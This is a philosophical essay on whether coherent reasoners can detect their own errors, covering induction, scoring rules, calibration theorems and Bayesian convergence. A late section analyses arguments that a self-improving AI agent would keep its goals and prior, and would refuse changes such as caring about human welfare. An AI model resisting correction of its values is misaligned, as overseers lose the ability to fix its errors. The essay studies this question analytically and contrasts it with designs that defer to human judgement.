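The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky introduces such a rule in *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences. Someone draws nine balls from an urn, and three are red and six white. If the urn began with ten red and ten white balls and drawn balls are not put back, the probability that the next ball is red is 7/11. If each draw has the same unknown chance of being red, and every value of that chance was equally likely beforehand, the probability is 4/11. The evidence is the same in both cases, but the priors differ.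 With the first prior, each red ball drawn makes another less likely, which is correct for an urn that is running out of red balls.

Yudkowsky then imagines minds that reason this way about everything, so that the more often something has happened, the less they expect it to happen again. He calls them *anti-Laplacian*, after the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, whose rule of succession gives the probability of another success after *s* successes and *f* failures as (*s* + 1)/(*s* + *f* + 2). The simplest way to reverse the rule is to use (*f* + 1)/(*s* + *f* + 2).

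The table shows a reasoner who uses the reversed rule and predicts every evening that the sun will not rise. The reasoner starts with no evidence and even odds.

| Sunrises seen, with no failures | Credence in another sunrise, by Laplace's rule | Credence in another sunrise, by the reversed rule | The reasoner's failed predictions | Its credence that its next prediction will be right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
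| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 10 | 0.92 |
| 98 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 98 | 0.99 |

The last column comes from applying the reversed rule to the reasoner's own record. Ten failures and no successes give a probability of 11/12 that the next prediction will succeed. This equals the reasoner's credence that the sun will not rise, so the two beliefs agree. Its credences obey the laws of probability, and it remembers every failure accurately. In Yudkowsky's version, these minds justify keeping a prior that never works by saying that it has never worked for them before.

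Unlike the owner of the ten bathroom scales, who had no internal signal of error, this reasoner has a very strong one, but its rule is to treat each failure as a reason for more confidence.

The reversed rule gives ten sunrises in a row a probability of 1/2 × 1/3 × … × 1/11, or about one in 40 million. Laplace's rule gives them a probability of one in 11. Suppose the reasoner started with a credence of one in a million that Laplace's rule was the right one for sunrises, and compared the two rules by Bayes' theorem. Its credence in Laplace's rule would be about 0.78 after ten mornings and about 0.98 after eleven. The error can last only if the reasoner gives the alternative no credence at all, or uses the same reversed standard to judge between rules.

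### Arguments that use the rule they defend

The anti-Laplacian reasoner's rule has always failed and ours has usually worked, but to conclude that ours will keep working, we have to assume that the future will resemble the past, which is the rule in question. David Hume made this objection in the eighteenth century.

*The Problem of Induction*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out Richard Braithwaite's 1953 distinction between two kinds of circular argument. A *premise-circular* argument has its conclusion among its premises, so it gives no reason to believe the conclusion. A *rule-circular* argument uses a rule of inference to conclude that the same rule is reliable. The usual defence of induction is rule-circular. Its only premise is that induction has worked so far, which anyone can check.

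Wesley Salmon, in *The Problem of Induction*, shows that two opposite rules for prediction can be defended equally well. The first is to expect the next case to be like most earlier ones. This rule has usually succeeded, so applying it to its own record implies that it will probably succeed next time. The second is to expect the next case to be unlike most earlier ones. This rule has usually failed, so applying it to its own record also implies that it will probably succeed next time. Both arguments have true premises, and each uses the rule it defends.

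Salmon also imagines a crystal gazer who looks into his crystal ball to find out whether crystal gazing works. He sees that crystal gazing will succeed and that science will have a run of bad luck.

Even deductive logic has arguments like this. *Affirming the consequent* is the fallacy of reasoning from "if P then Q" and "Q" to "P". Someone could argue that affirming the consequent is valid because if it is valid, then coal is black, and coal is black. Both premises are true and the argument follows the rule it is meant to justify, but the rule is still a fallacy.

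Salmon was answering the philosopher Max Black's defence of induction. Black would allow such arguments only for rules we have no independent reason to reject. Salmon asks what we should have said if nobody had ever noticed a fault in the opposite rule, and whether induction might be wrong for reasons most of us have not yet realised. Black thought that when we already have some reason to trust a rule, applying it to its own record can show that it is better or worse than we believed, though he did not claim to justify induction from nothing.

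The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends a similar position, that a way of reasoning is innocent until proven guilty, because justification has to start from the beliefs and methods we now have. Its example is memory, which we can test only by remembering how the tests came out. The encyclopedia rejects the opposite of induction mainly because that rule has typically led to false conclusions, which is an excellent reason for anyone who reasons inductively. But the anti-Laplacian reasoner takes the same history as a reason to keep the rule, so if it applied the principle by its own standards, it would judge its own rule innocent.

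Michael Dummett and Paul Boghossian have defended rule-circular justification in deductive logic. *Knowledge of Validity* explains that such defenders think it gives people who already use a rule a justification for believing that the rule is valid. They do not recommend using it against a sceptic who refuses to reason by the rule. They may be right, but this kind of justification does not help someone who wants to know whether their own basic rules are flawed, since a flawed rule can pass the same test.

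The two rules still differ in a way we can establish without assuming either. If induction began to fail regularly, people who applied it to its own record would lose confidence in it, whereas users of the reversed rule become more confident when it fails regularly. Only the inductive reasoners would discover that they were using the wrong rule for their world. A person can therefore ask of any rule they use whether repeated failure would make them give it up. This question is useful when the rule makes predictions, but much less useful for a rule about which moral arguments to trust, because people have no agreed record of that rule's failures.

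### Using the mind one has

Yudkowsky accepts that we cannot examine our minds without using them, but he sees this as no reason to stop examining them. He treats "Should I trust my brain?" as an ordinary question, and asks how well the brain works in practice and on which kinds of problem. If a principle of reasoning turns out badly by his own judgment, he changes it and re-examines everything with the improved one. He contrasts this with declaring that some assumption cannot be justified and that nobody should examine it further. He adds that a mind with no assumptions could not do better, because it could no more follow an argument than a rock could.

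Yudkowsky gives an example to show that he does not accept every circular argument. Someone writes on a sheet of paper that everything on the sheet is true and that a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams. The sheet supports itself, but we know of no process by which writing it could have brought it into line with the facts about helium. The brain did go through such a process, because natural selection would quickly have eliminated creatures who expected that whatever had always happened would stop happening. Yudkowsky admits that most minds generated at random and left to become coherent would probably be wrong, but answers that evolution did not generate ours at random.

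He also describes how people lose a religious faith. While they still believe, they notice that prayers go unanswered, or that the story of creation makes little sense even on its own premises. They do this without first emptying their minds and judging the faith from outside. This is Neurath's kind of repair, and it works because believers share most of their beliefs and abilities with everyone else.

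The reply answers the demand for a justification that assumes nothing, since nobody could meet that demand. It also makes people more likely to find their errors, because someone who exempts no belief from question has more chances to notice a conflict. Both advantages depend on the starting point being good enough. The anti-Laplacian reasoner could follow Yudkowsky's advice exactly, questioning its rule with all the intelligence it has, and would end up more confident in the rule. Yudkowsky acknowledges this dependence when he jokes that one lesson is not to be born with a stupid prior. He believes that common sense can tell his kind of loop from a vicious circle, but concedes that a person determined to trust a sheet of paper with "Trust me" written on it would call that a reflective loop too.

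The appeal to evolution supports trusting some abilities much more than others. A creature that expected food to stop nourishing it because food had always nourished it before would soon have starved. Aristotle's belief that slavery was justified did him no such harm. Natural selection removes errors that reduce survival or reproduction, but not moral errors that do no harm to the people who hold them.

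### How common are fully coherent errors?

The anti-Laplacian reasoner is an invention, and real people are far less consistent. In a footnote to *Some Uses of Reflective Equilibrium* (2014), the philosopher Elijah Millgram says that coherent, well-worked-out positions are rare in his experience. When he examines a typical position from the inside, including his own, it turns out to be incoherent. He is responding to Menachem Fisch and Yitzhak Benbaji, who argue that people need a trusted outside critic before they can give up an entrenched view. Millgram agrees that such views are hard to dislodge, but he blames their holders for being poorly trained or refusing to look at the flaws. In Plato's dialogue, for example, Euthyphro says he is late for an appointment instead of answering Socrates' objections.

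If Millgram is right, internal criticism can achieve more than the village clocks example suggests. Most flawed views would contain the conflict needed for a repair, and the main obstacle would be people's unwillingness to pursue it. This fits the example of religious doubt and is a good reason not to treat the anti-Laplacian reasoner as typical.

Millgram's report is weaker evidence that coherent errors are rare, because it describes experience and gives no count. Testing a position only against its own commitments also cannot distinguish a coherent error from a coherent truth, since neither produces a contradiction, so this method could not reveal how many coherent errors there are. An error can also escape notice in a view that is not fully coherent. For example, a person with many contradictory opinions about diet can also be wrong about their weight because their scales are faulty, and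 resolving all the contradictions would not correct that mistake.

Reflection also raises the share of errors that are coherent. When people find a contradiction and correct the belief responsible, they remove an error that internal criticism can find, while errors that conflict with no other belief remain. Coherent errors could therefore be a small share of the mistakes in people's present views but a large share of those left after long, careful reflection.

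Millgram proposes that when a person's views reach equilibrium, they should treat this as a sign to adopt some alien and critical views, perhaps tentatively. That would supply new conflicts after the old ones had run out, as the railway did for the village. But the person would still use the rules they already had to decide which alien views to try and which side to believe when old and new views conflicted.

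## Why does a consistent reasoner expect to be right?

A person who has removed every contradiction from their beliefs may still wonder how accurate those beliefs are. If their credences obey the laws of probability, they can use them to calculate an estimate. On the usual measures of accuracy, they will always expect their own credences, whatever these are, to be more accurate than any particular alternative.

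### Scoring a credence

The usual measure of inaccuracy for a single claim is the *Brier penalty*, the square of the difference between a credence and the truth, where a true claim counts as 1 and a false one as 0. Suppose Ruth has credence 0.9 that it will rain tomorrow, and Omar has credence 0.3. Ruth's penalty is (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 if it rains and 0.9² = 0.81 if it stays dry. Weighting these by her own credence, she expects a penalty of 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. Omar's penalties are 0.49 and 0.09, so by the same calculation she expects his penalty to be 0.45, higher than hers. Omar weights the same four penalties by his own credence and expects Ruth's penalty to be higher than his.

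| | Expected penalty for Ruth's 0.9 | Expected penalty for Omar's 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| By Ruth's credence | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| By Omar's credence | 0.57 | 0.21 |

In general, someone with credence *p* expects a credence of *q* to bring a penalty of

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The first term on the right does not depend on *q*, and the second is zero only when *q* equals *p*. Ruth and Omar each expect the other's credence to receive a larger penalty than their own, by (0.9 − 0.3)², or 0.36. Omar expects a larger penalty for himself than Ruth expects for herself, because he is less sure. He still has no reason to copy her, since by his own credence, adopting hers would raise his expected penalty to 0.57.

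The statistician with the ten faulty scales is in Ruth's position. Someone who reports 72.0 kg with a standard error of 0.03 kg expects a squared error of about 0.001, but the actual squared error is about 4.

A scoring rule is *strictly proper* if every coherent reasoner expects their own credences to score better than any other credences about the same claims. Pérez Carballo (2023) explains in *Generalized Immodesty Principles in Epistemic Utility Theory* that such rules also reward honesty, because a forecaster cannot expect to gain by reporting anything except what they think.

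Some natural-looking measures lack this property. If the penalty is the distance from the truth instead of its square, Ruth expects a penalty of 0.18 from her own credence and only 0.1 from complete certainty of rain, so she would have a reason to exaggerate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* gives a worse case. Exactly one of three claims is true, and a coherent reasoner gives each a credence of 1/3, so the distances add up to 4/3. Someone who incoherently gives all three a credence of 0 has a total of only 1, whichever claim is true. With squared distances, the totals are 2/3 and 1, so the coherent reasoner does better.

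Under a strictly proper rule for measuring accuracy, anyone with coherent credences expects their own to be more accurate than any others. The encyclopedia gives an argument for such rules, adapted from the philosopher James Joyce. For any coherent set of credences, a person could learn that those numbers are the objective chances, and nothing else. The argument assumes that the only rational response would be to adopt them. But if the person then expected other credences to be at least as accurate, switching would be permissible, which contradicts that assumption. Alan Hájek objects that some claims may have no chances. The encyclopedia suggests that ethical and mathematical claims could be among them, so this argument is weakest for the claims that moral reflection deals with.

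The comparison is also limited to rivals with opinions about the same claims. Pérez Carballo points out that under the Brier penalty, anyone who is uncertain about something expects a better score from credences that cover fewer questions. Ruth expects a penalty of 0.09 for her credence in rain but 0 for her certainty that it will either rain or not. If she could choose which questions to answer, she would expect to do best by having no opinion on rain.

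### A method that approves of itself

The idea goes back to *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971) by David Lewis (not the C. I. Lewis who wrote about witnesses). An inductive method, in his sense, is a systematic rule for turning evidence into degrees of belief. Someone choosing a method wants the most accurate one, but estimating accuracy already requires an inductive method. Lewis compares this to choosing among consumer magazines that each rank consumer magazines. To use the rankings, a reader must already know which magazine to trust.

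David Lewis calls a method *immodest* if someone who uses it to estimate the accuracy of the competing methods will find none more accurate than their own. Immodesty does little to recommend a method because it is, Lewis writes, "too easy to come by." For example, a crystal gazer who consults his ball about crystal gazing also has an immodest method.

He nevertheless thinks that a method has to be immodest to deserve trust. If a person fully trusts a method, and a rival is more accurate by that method's estimates, they ought to switch to the rival. They would have to keep switching until they reached a method by whose estimates no rival was more accurate, so a person can stably trust only an immodest method. This requirement gives no basis for choosing among immodest methods.

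How much it excludes depends on the competitors. David Lewis tested it on a family of rules that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap had studied. Each rule adds λ imaginary observations, divided equally among the possible outcomes, to the real ones and uses an outcome's frequency in the combined sample as the credence in that outcome. With two possible outcomes and λ = 2, this is Laplace's rule of succession. A large λ makes a person slow to learn. After ten sunrises, someone who uses Laplace's rule has credence 0.92 in another, while someone with λ = 2,000 has credence 1,010/2,010, or about 0.50.

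Under a measure of accuracy that Carnap had used, exactly one value of λ was immodest on any given evidence, which at first looked useful. But when all the observations so far had been alike, or when there were none, that value was 0. A person with λ = 0 who has seen one sunrise is absurdly certain of the next. Lewis suspected that the accuracy measure was at fault. His *Spielman and Lewis on Inductive Immodesty* (1974) describes a correction by Stephen Spielman, who proposed that estimates of accuracy should ignore circumstances the evidence has already ruled out. Spielman proved that every value of λ is then immodest on any evidence. So two people who learn at different rates can each examine their own rule, find none better, and still disagree about what will happen next.

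### Certain of being calibrated

*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), by the statistician Philip Dawid, shows that coherent forecasters must be certain that their forecasts will match observed frequencies in the long run. In Dawid's setting, a forecaster states a probability of rain every evening, knowing the outcomes of all earlier forecasts. A critic picks a set of test days using any rule that relies only on information available the evening before, such as "days given a probability near 30 percent" or "days after a rainy day". Dawid's theorem says that if the set of test days grows without limit, the forecaster must believe, with probability one by their own credences, that the difference between the average forecast for those days and the proportion that are rainy will shrink to zero.

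The proof starts with each day's error, which is the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for dry) minus the forecast. Given what the forecaster knows the evening before, the expected error is zero, because the forecast is what they expect the outcome to be. The running total of these errors is a *martingale*, like a gambler's net winnings in a fair game. Each day's error has a variance of at most 1/4, and errors on different days are uncorrelated, so the standard deviation of the average error over the first *n* test days is at most 1/(2√*n*), which is 0.005 for 10,000 days.

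To show that the average error shrinks to zero, Dawid divides the error on the first test day by 1, on the second by 2, on the third by 3 and so on, then adds up the results. The variance of this total is at most 1/4 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = π²/24, or about 0.41. Because the total is a martingale with bounded variance, it converges with probability one, and a standard lemma then implies that the average error shrinks to zero.

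Every expectation and variance in this argument is calculated from the forecaster's own credences, not from the actual weather. The desert-dweller who gives rain a credence of 0.9 every morning, and regards the days as independent, is certain that nine days in ten will be wet. It is also coherent to be sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and no even-numbered day, an example the statistician Joseph Kadane gives in a comment printed with Dawid's article.

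Suppose that each evening a forecaster names a median for the next day's maximum temperature in Denver, a value the forecaster thinks the temperature is equally likely to exceed or fall below. Over many days, 80 percent of the temperatures exceed the median. This would suggest to almost anyone that the forecasts run too low. But the forecaster knew the earlier results when naming each median and still gave a probability of one half to exceeding it. A coherent forecaster must therefore treat the results as independent, like tosses of a fair coin, so a long run of temperatures above the median has no bearing on the next one. Dawid concludes that such a forecaster "must completely discount the possibility" of being miscalibrated, however strong the evidence.

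A daily forecaster who already knows their track record cannot coherently recalibrate by adjusting their probabilities to match it. Suppose it rains on only 20 percent of the days to which they give 30 percent, so they start saying 20 whenever they feel inclined to say 30. They already knew the record when they arrived at 30 percent, so they would be giving the same event two probabilities on the same information, which is incoherent. Someone who guesses a batch of unrelated quantities, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower and the freezing point of mercury, and then sees the answers may be able to recalibrate coherently, because they gave their first numbers before they had the record.

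Coherent forecasters do learn from data. Someone who uses Laplace's rule moves steadily towards the observed frequency of rain. But they learn only in the way their prior set at the start, and they cannot learn that the prior was a bad one. Suppose the chance of rain is really 0.8 after a wet day and 0.2 after a dry one. Half of all days are then wet, so the forecasts settle near 0.5 and look perfectly calibrated overall. Yet the forecaster still says 0.5 after a wet day, when the chance is 0.8, because the order of the days is irrelevant under their prior.

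Dawid found it disturbing that coherent forecasters must give probability zero to their own miscalibration. Miscalibration happens often, and many statisticians accept Cromwell's rule, which says that nobody should give probability zero to something that could happen. Dawid wrote that this conflict had shaken his confidence in the theory of coherence as a universal standard. He recommended that people treat their own credences like a computer program for medical diagnosis, which doctors use while it seems to work and modify or discard when its record is poor. He admitted that this approach is incoherent and that nothing guarantees it will do better.

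Kadane accepted the theorem but was much less troubled by it. He argued that no person could write down a complete prior, because it would have to specify a response to every possible history, including scientific theories nobody has yet thought of. He also asked why someone who had written one should change anything now. His first point is a good reason to think that people can follow Dawid's advice. They have only fragments of a prior, so when they react to a bad record they are partly deciding what to think about a case they had never considered. A reasoner who has specified their views more completely has less room for this kind of correction.

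Dawid thought it doubtful, though not impossible, that some coherent set of credences could escape the conflict by being well calibrated whatever happened. David Oakes showed in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (1985) that none can. For any coherent forecaster, we can imagine weather in which the true chance of rain depends on the forecast. After a forecast of *x* up to 0.5, the chance of rain is *x* + 0.5. After a higher forecast, it is 1 − *x*. A forecast of 30 percent brings an 80 percent chance of rain, and a forecast of 90 percent brings a 10 percent chance. No forecast ever equals the chance that follows it, so if the forecaster repeats any forecast indefinitely, the frequency of rain after it will not match it. Real weather does not depend on forecasts, but Dawid's question was about all possible sequences of weather, so one bad sequence for each forecaster is enough to answer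 it.

### Is this arrogance?

Similar theorems concern a reasoner's credence in a single hypothesis. Under general conditions, a coherent reasoner who will eventually observe everything relevant is certain that this credence will approach 1 if the hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false. *Bayesians*, who hold that rational credences obey the laws of probability and change by Bayes' theorem, have often found this reassuring because it suggests that the choice of prior will not matter in the end. In *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013), Gordon Belot considers it an embarrassment ("orgulity" is an old word for pride).

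His reasoner sees an endless sequence of zeros and ones, digit by digit, and has to judge whether the sequence has some property that no finite stretch can settle, such as being all zeros from some point on. To see what can go wrong, suppose the reasoner gives credence 1/2 to the hypothesis that a fair coin produces all the digits, and 1/2 to the hypothesis that the coin tossing stops at some point and only zeros follow. Under the second hypothesis, the tossing stops before the first digit with probability 1/2, after the first with probability 1/4, after the second with probability 1/8, and so on. The digits then arrive as follows.

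| Latest digits | Total digits seen | Credence that the sequence ends in zeros forever |
|---|---|---|
| A one, then 2 zeros | 3 | 0.58 |
| A one | 4 | 0.06 |
| 5 zeros | 9 | 0.57 |
| A one | 10 | 0.001 |
| 11 zeros | 21 | 0.57 |

If the pattern continues, with each run of zeros slightly longer than everything before it, the credence will keep rising above one half and collapsing forever. The hypothesis is false because the ones never stop, but the reasoner never settles on that answer. The reasoner had initially given this kind of failure a probability of zero.

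Belot shows that the same thing can happen to anyone who is *open-minded* about the question, meaning that whatever digits they have seen, some continuations would bring their credence to one half or more and others would bring it below. He illustrates how common the sequences that cause this are with a game in which two players take turns adding blocks of digits. The first player wants the reasoner's opinion to settle, and the second wants it to keep changing. The second player can always win by adding, on every turn, a block that brings the credence to at least one half and then one that brings it below. Mathematicians define a typical sequence in a way that corresponds to this game and doesn't use probabilities. By that definition, open-minded reasoners fail on typical sequences, even though they are certain that they will succeed.

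A person could inspect the available priors, choose the best, and still think there was some chance it would mislead them. Belot objects that Bayesians must call this thought incoherent, so their theory requires a kind of arrogance. Adjusting the prior does not help much, because a new prior that fixes the old one's failures will have infinitely many of its own.

He also reports a 1963 theorem of David Freedman's that comes closer to a coherent error. It concerns a chance process with infinitely many possible outcomes. For any two hypotheses about the chances, there is a prior that leaves the first open. Yet if the first is true, someone who starts from that prior will almost certainly settle on the second, with ever greater confidence, as evidence accumulates without limit.

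One reply, from Adam Elga in *Bayesian Humility* (2016), is that the argument has no force against Bayesians who reject *countable additivity*. Under this rule, the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive possibilities occurs is the sum of their separate probabilities. Without it, someone could give every ticket in an infinite lottery zero probability of winning and still be sure that one will win. The convergence theorem can then fail, and a coherent reasoner may doubt that they will reach the truth.

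That lets a forecaster be humble about the infinite future, but it hardly changes their confidence about long finite records. The variance calculation above still applies because it adds up only finitely many probabilities. By that calculation, a forecaster gives a probability of at most 1 percent to an average error of 0.05 or more over 10,000 days. Dawid also believed that his general conclusion would hold without countable additivity.

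Simon Huttegger, in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* (2015), doubts that infinite sequences should worry anyone who only sees finite ones. He shows that if a prior gives every finite string of digits a positive probability, every initial stretch of a sequence on which the reasoner fails also begins a sequence on which they succeed, and vice versa, so the reasoner can't tell from observations which kind they are seeing. He therefore uses a version of probability theory that treats two events as the same when the prior gives probability zero to the difference between them, which makes the failures disappear. He also denies that open-mindedness is always a virtue, since nobody can be open-minded in Belot's sense about every question at once.

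This is a reasonable answer to the charge of arrogance, but it is less comforting to someone looking for signs of their own errors, because it means they could not learn from any finite amount of data which kind of sequence they were in. Which differences have probability zero also depends on the prior. In a later paper, *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth* (2022), Huttegger concedes that something about the theorem is troubling when no finite evidence comes close to settling a hypothesis. He uses a theory of probability with infinitely small numbers to show that a reasoner can assign a positive probability to failure on some such hypotheses.

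In *Pride and Probability* (2024), Francesca Zaffora Blando keeps the standard theory and asks how often Belot's problem arises. It never arises for some questions, such as estimating a temperature, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, from its binary digits. The first twenty digits fix the value to within about one part in a million. The reasoner's estimate is an average over the values that remain possible, so it must be at least that close. If the prior rules out no finite string of digits, the estimate converges to the truth on every sequence. The same holds for any continuous quantity, meaning one whose value a long enough run of early digits fixes as closely as one likes. But she also shows that every sufficiently complex class of questions includes some on which success is untypical in Belot's sense.

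Her result depends on the prior. The guarantee fails if a person is certain that the first digit will be a one and it is a zero. The result also requires the digits to contain the answer. Belot gives the example of asking whether a coin is a nickel, a dime or a quarter. No number of tosses will reveal this, and Bayesians do not expect to find out. Similarly, the readings from the ten scales cannot separate weight from bias, and no convergence theorem required the statistician to leave the bias out.

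### Flaws an agent would keep

People judge possible changes to their values by the values they already have, much as Ruth judged Omar's credence by her own. In *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, Yudkowsky (2016) applies this to an artificial agent that can rewrite itself. The title refers to any feature of an agent that could take several forms, where an agent with any one of those forms would choose to keep it, other things being equal.

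His main example is an agent's goals. If someone offered Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people, he would refuse it, because he would foresee the killings and he objects to them now. An agent that wants only to make paperclips would likewise refuse a change that made it care about human welfare, because it would then make fewer paperclips. Each agent applies its own standard correctly when it refuses to change.

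Other faults hinder the agent by its own standards. Yudkowsky's examples are trouble with general relativity, losing to humans at poker and crashing at the sight of a picture of a dolphin. Nearly any goal is easier to reach without such faults, so an agent that was getting better at improving itself would probably remove them without special help. He groups two other features with goals.

| Feature | What a self-improving agent would probably do | Why |
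|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding physics, playing poker badly, crashing on certain images | Fix it | It hinders almost any goal |
| What the agent wants | Keep it | It judges every change by how well the change serves what it wants now |
| Its decision theory, the rule by which it chooses actions | Keep it, for at least some rules | Different rules can each approve of themselves |
| Its prior | Keep it, apart from updating on evidence | By its own prior, any other looks less accurate |

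Relevant evidence will usually correct a prior that gives the truth some credence, so the flaws that persist are a credence of zero in the truth, or a way of weighing possibilities that the agent never has cause to regret. Yudkowsky mentions *Pascal's mugging*, in which a stranger promises an unimaginably large reward in return for a small payment. An agent with certain priors would pay, because the size of the promised reward outweighs its tiny probability. The agent has calculated correctly from its own credences, even though the result looks like a bug to us.

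Goals are even harder to correct, because a goal implies no predictions that could fail. Yudkowsky adds that when the boundaries of a concept depend on values, an agent may not find a simple definition of it, however much it learns about the world. The agent could discover relativity on its own, but someone would have to tell it which of several consistent sets of values people had in mind.

Human motives are usually less settled than this. Many smokers would gladly take a pill that removed their craving for cigarettes. The craving conflicts with other things they want, so they reject it when they reflect on it. A value is one of Yudkowsky's stable features only if it does not conflict with the person's other values.

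Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agrees in a comment under the entry that such features will not correct themselves, but disagrees about what to do. Designers could work out the right prior and decision theory in advance and build those in, or they could build a system that defers to human judgement, including the judgement people would reach after reflection, and treats its first settings as temporary. He thinks the second approach is significantly more promising, because designers seem to need the same techniques anyway to make a system defer to human values. He is unconvinced by Yudkowsky's argument that bad temporary settings could cause a catastrophe before anyone replaced them, at least for the kinds of system he has in mind, where problems such as blackmail and Pascal's mugging do not seem to come up.

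A coherent reasoner can defer in this way. Ruth expects her 0.9 to do better than any particular number someone might name, but she can still expect to do worse than a neighbour who has looked at a rain radar, as long as she doesn't know what the neighbour will say. If the radar is never wrong, the neighbour's credence will be 1 or 0 and will incur no penalty, while Ruth expects a penalty of 0.09 from her own. She will accept the neighbour's answer because she already believes that the radar is reliable. Similarly, a system of Christiano's second kind would need to trust human reflection from the start. Its designers would have to build in that trust, because a paperclip-maker without it would have no reason to acquire it. The system would also adopt any errors that human reflection had failed to remove.

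## When do failed predictions expose a bias, and when do they miss it?

Ruth's credences lead her to expect good forecasts, but the weather doesn't depend on her credences. Failed predictions can therefore reveal flaws that a consistency check would miss. Whether they do depends partly on her prior and partly on which outcomes she sees.

### Shared evidence and different priors

Under favourable conditions, people who start with very different beliefs end up making the same forecasts. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* explains a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins about two people who watch the same endless series of events. If Ruth's prior gives positive probability to every event that Omar's does, he is certain that her forecasts of the whole future will come to match his. If the reverse also holds, she is certain of it too. The theorem also applies with the true chances in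 place of Omar's prior, so if Ruth gives positive probability to every event that has a positive chance of happening, her forecasts will approach the true chances with probability one.

One of Carnap's learners from the previous section adds 2 imaginary observations to the real ones, and another adds 2,000. If it rains on 30 percent of days, their credences in rain are 0.33 and 0.50 after 10 days, and 0.30 and 0.43 after 1,000 days. After 100,000 days, both credences are 0.30.

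The condition can fail even when two people agree on which finite records are possible. Suppose Ruth is sure that every day has an independent 0.5 chance of rain, and Omar is sure that the chance is 0.3. Both give positive probability to every possible record of the next thousand days. But Ruth gives zero probability to a long-run frequency of 30 percent, which Omar is certain of, so their forecasts will never merge.

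The theorem also covers only what people observe. Someone who trusts the ten bathroom scales and someone who is sure the scales read 2 kg too high will soon make the same forecast for the next reading, but they will never agree about the person's weight.

### A model that leaves out the truth

If every hypothesis under consideration is false, evidence still favours some of them over others. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions a reasoner's credence ends up confined to a particular set of hypotheses, which may contain more than one. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved that credence gathers around the hypotheses with the smallest *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from the truth. This quantity measures how fast, on average, evidence counts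 against a hypothesis in comparison with the truth. If the true chance of rain is *p* and a hypothesis puts it at *q*, the divergence per day is

*p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

Suppose the true chance of rain is 0.5, but a forecaster considers only 0.4 and 0.7. Their divergences from the true chance are 0.020 and 0.087, so 0.4 is nearer. If the forecaster starts with even odds, then after 100 days, half of them wet, the odds favour 0.4 by about 800 to 1. After 1,000 days, half of them wet, the odds exceed 10²⁸ to 1, and the forecaster is almost completely certain of a false hypothesis.

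Berk also gave an example in which beliefs never settle. This can happen when two wrong hypotheses are equally close to the truth, such as 0.4 and 0.6 in the same climate. The odds in favour of 0.6 are then 1.5 raised to the number of wet days minus the number of dry days. After 1,000 days that difference is typically about 30 in either direction, which gives odds of more than 100,000 to 1 for one of the hypotheses. But the difference eventually returns to zero and changes sign, again and again, so the forecaster alternates forever between being nearly certain of one hypothesis and nearly certain of the other.

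### Checking a model against the data

Bayes' theorem only compares the hypotheses with one another, whereas a *predictive check* compares them with the data. The forecaster uses the fitted model to simulate many records of the same length as the real one, calculates some feature of each, such as the number of wet days, and checks whether the real record would be unusual among them. If the chance of rain is 0.4, a thousand days should contain about 400 wet ones, with a standard deviation of 15, but the real record has 500. The forecaster who was nearly certain of 0.4 can now see that it is a bad hypothesis, even though it was better than the alternative.

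Dawid credits the statistician George Box with a similar view of science, in which researchers build a series of models, test each against the facts and replace it when it no longer seems to fit. In *Philosophy and the Practice of Bayesian Statistics* (2013), Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi defended this practice and distinguished checking a model from updating credences within it. A coherent forecaster expects to pass any such check, so replacing the model after a failure means departing from the original prior.

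A check detects only the kind of fault it tests for. Suppose wet and dry days alternate, and a forecaster gives a 50 percent chance of rain every day. Half of all days are wet, so the forecasts are perfectly calibrated overall. But it never rains the day after a wet day, so checking only those days would expose the error. Dawid recommends this selection for testing a model that treats days as independent, because such a model would pass the overall check in almost any climate.

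The selection exposes the forecaster's error when wet and dry days strictly alternate, but not for every pattern. The table shows how often it rains on the selected days in three climates, each with a fixed cycle of wet (W) and dry (D) days. The forecaster always gives a 50 percent chance of rain, so any other frequency exposes the error.

| Repeating pattern | All days | Day after a wet day | Two days after a wet day | Eight days after a wet day |
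|---|---|---|---|---|
| W D | 50% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| W W D D | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| D D D W D W W W | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Anyone who knew the third pattern could forecast it perfectly, yet the 50 percent forecasts pass three of the four checks. Adding checks doesn't remove the difficulty, because for any number of days there is a repeating pattern on which these forecasts pass every check based only on that many preceding days. Running many checks also produces false alarms. If a sound model has a 5 percent chance of failing each of twenty independent checks, it has a 64 percent chance of failing at least one. Dawid saw no clear logical principles for choosing among checks, though he thought a failure was most telling when the forecaster had chosen the check in advance.

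A cleverer check can expose the alternating weather, but no check that uses only the readings can expose the bathroom scales' wrong factory setting.

### Errors that never meet the evidence

Forecasters see tomorrow's weather whatever they predict, but people who choose between actions often see only the results of the one they chose. Suppose option A pays 0.5 a round and option B pays 0.7, but an agent believes that B pays 0.4. The agent always chooses A and correctly predicts that it will get 0.5, so no failed prediction exposes its mistake about B. Over a thousand rounds, it earns 200 less than it would have by choosing B.

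In 1993, Drew Fudenberg and David Levine named such situations in games *self-confirming equilibria*. Each player does what is best given their beliefs. Those beliefs are right about everything the players observe, but they may be wrong about what would happen if someone acted differently.

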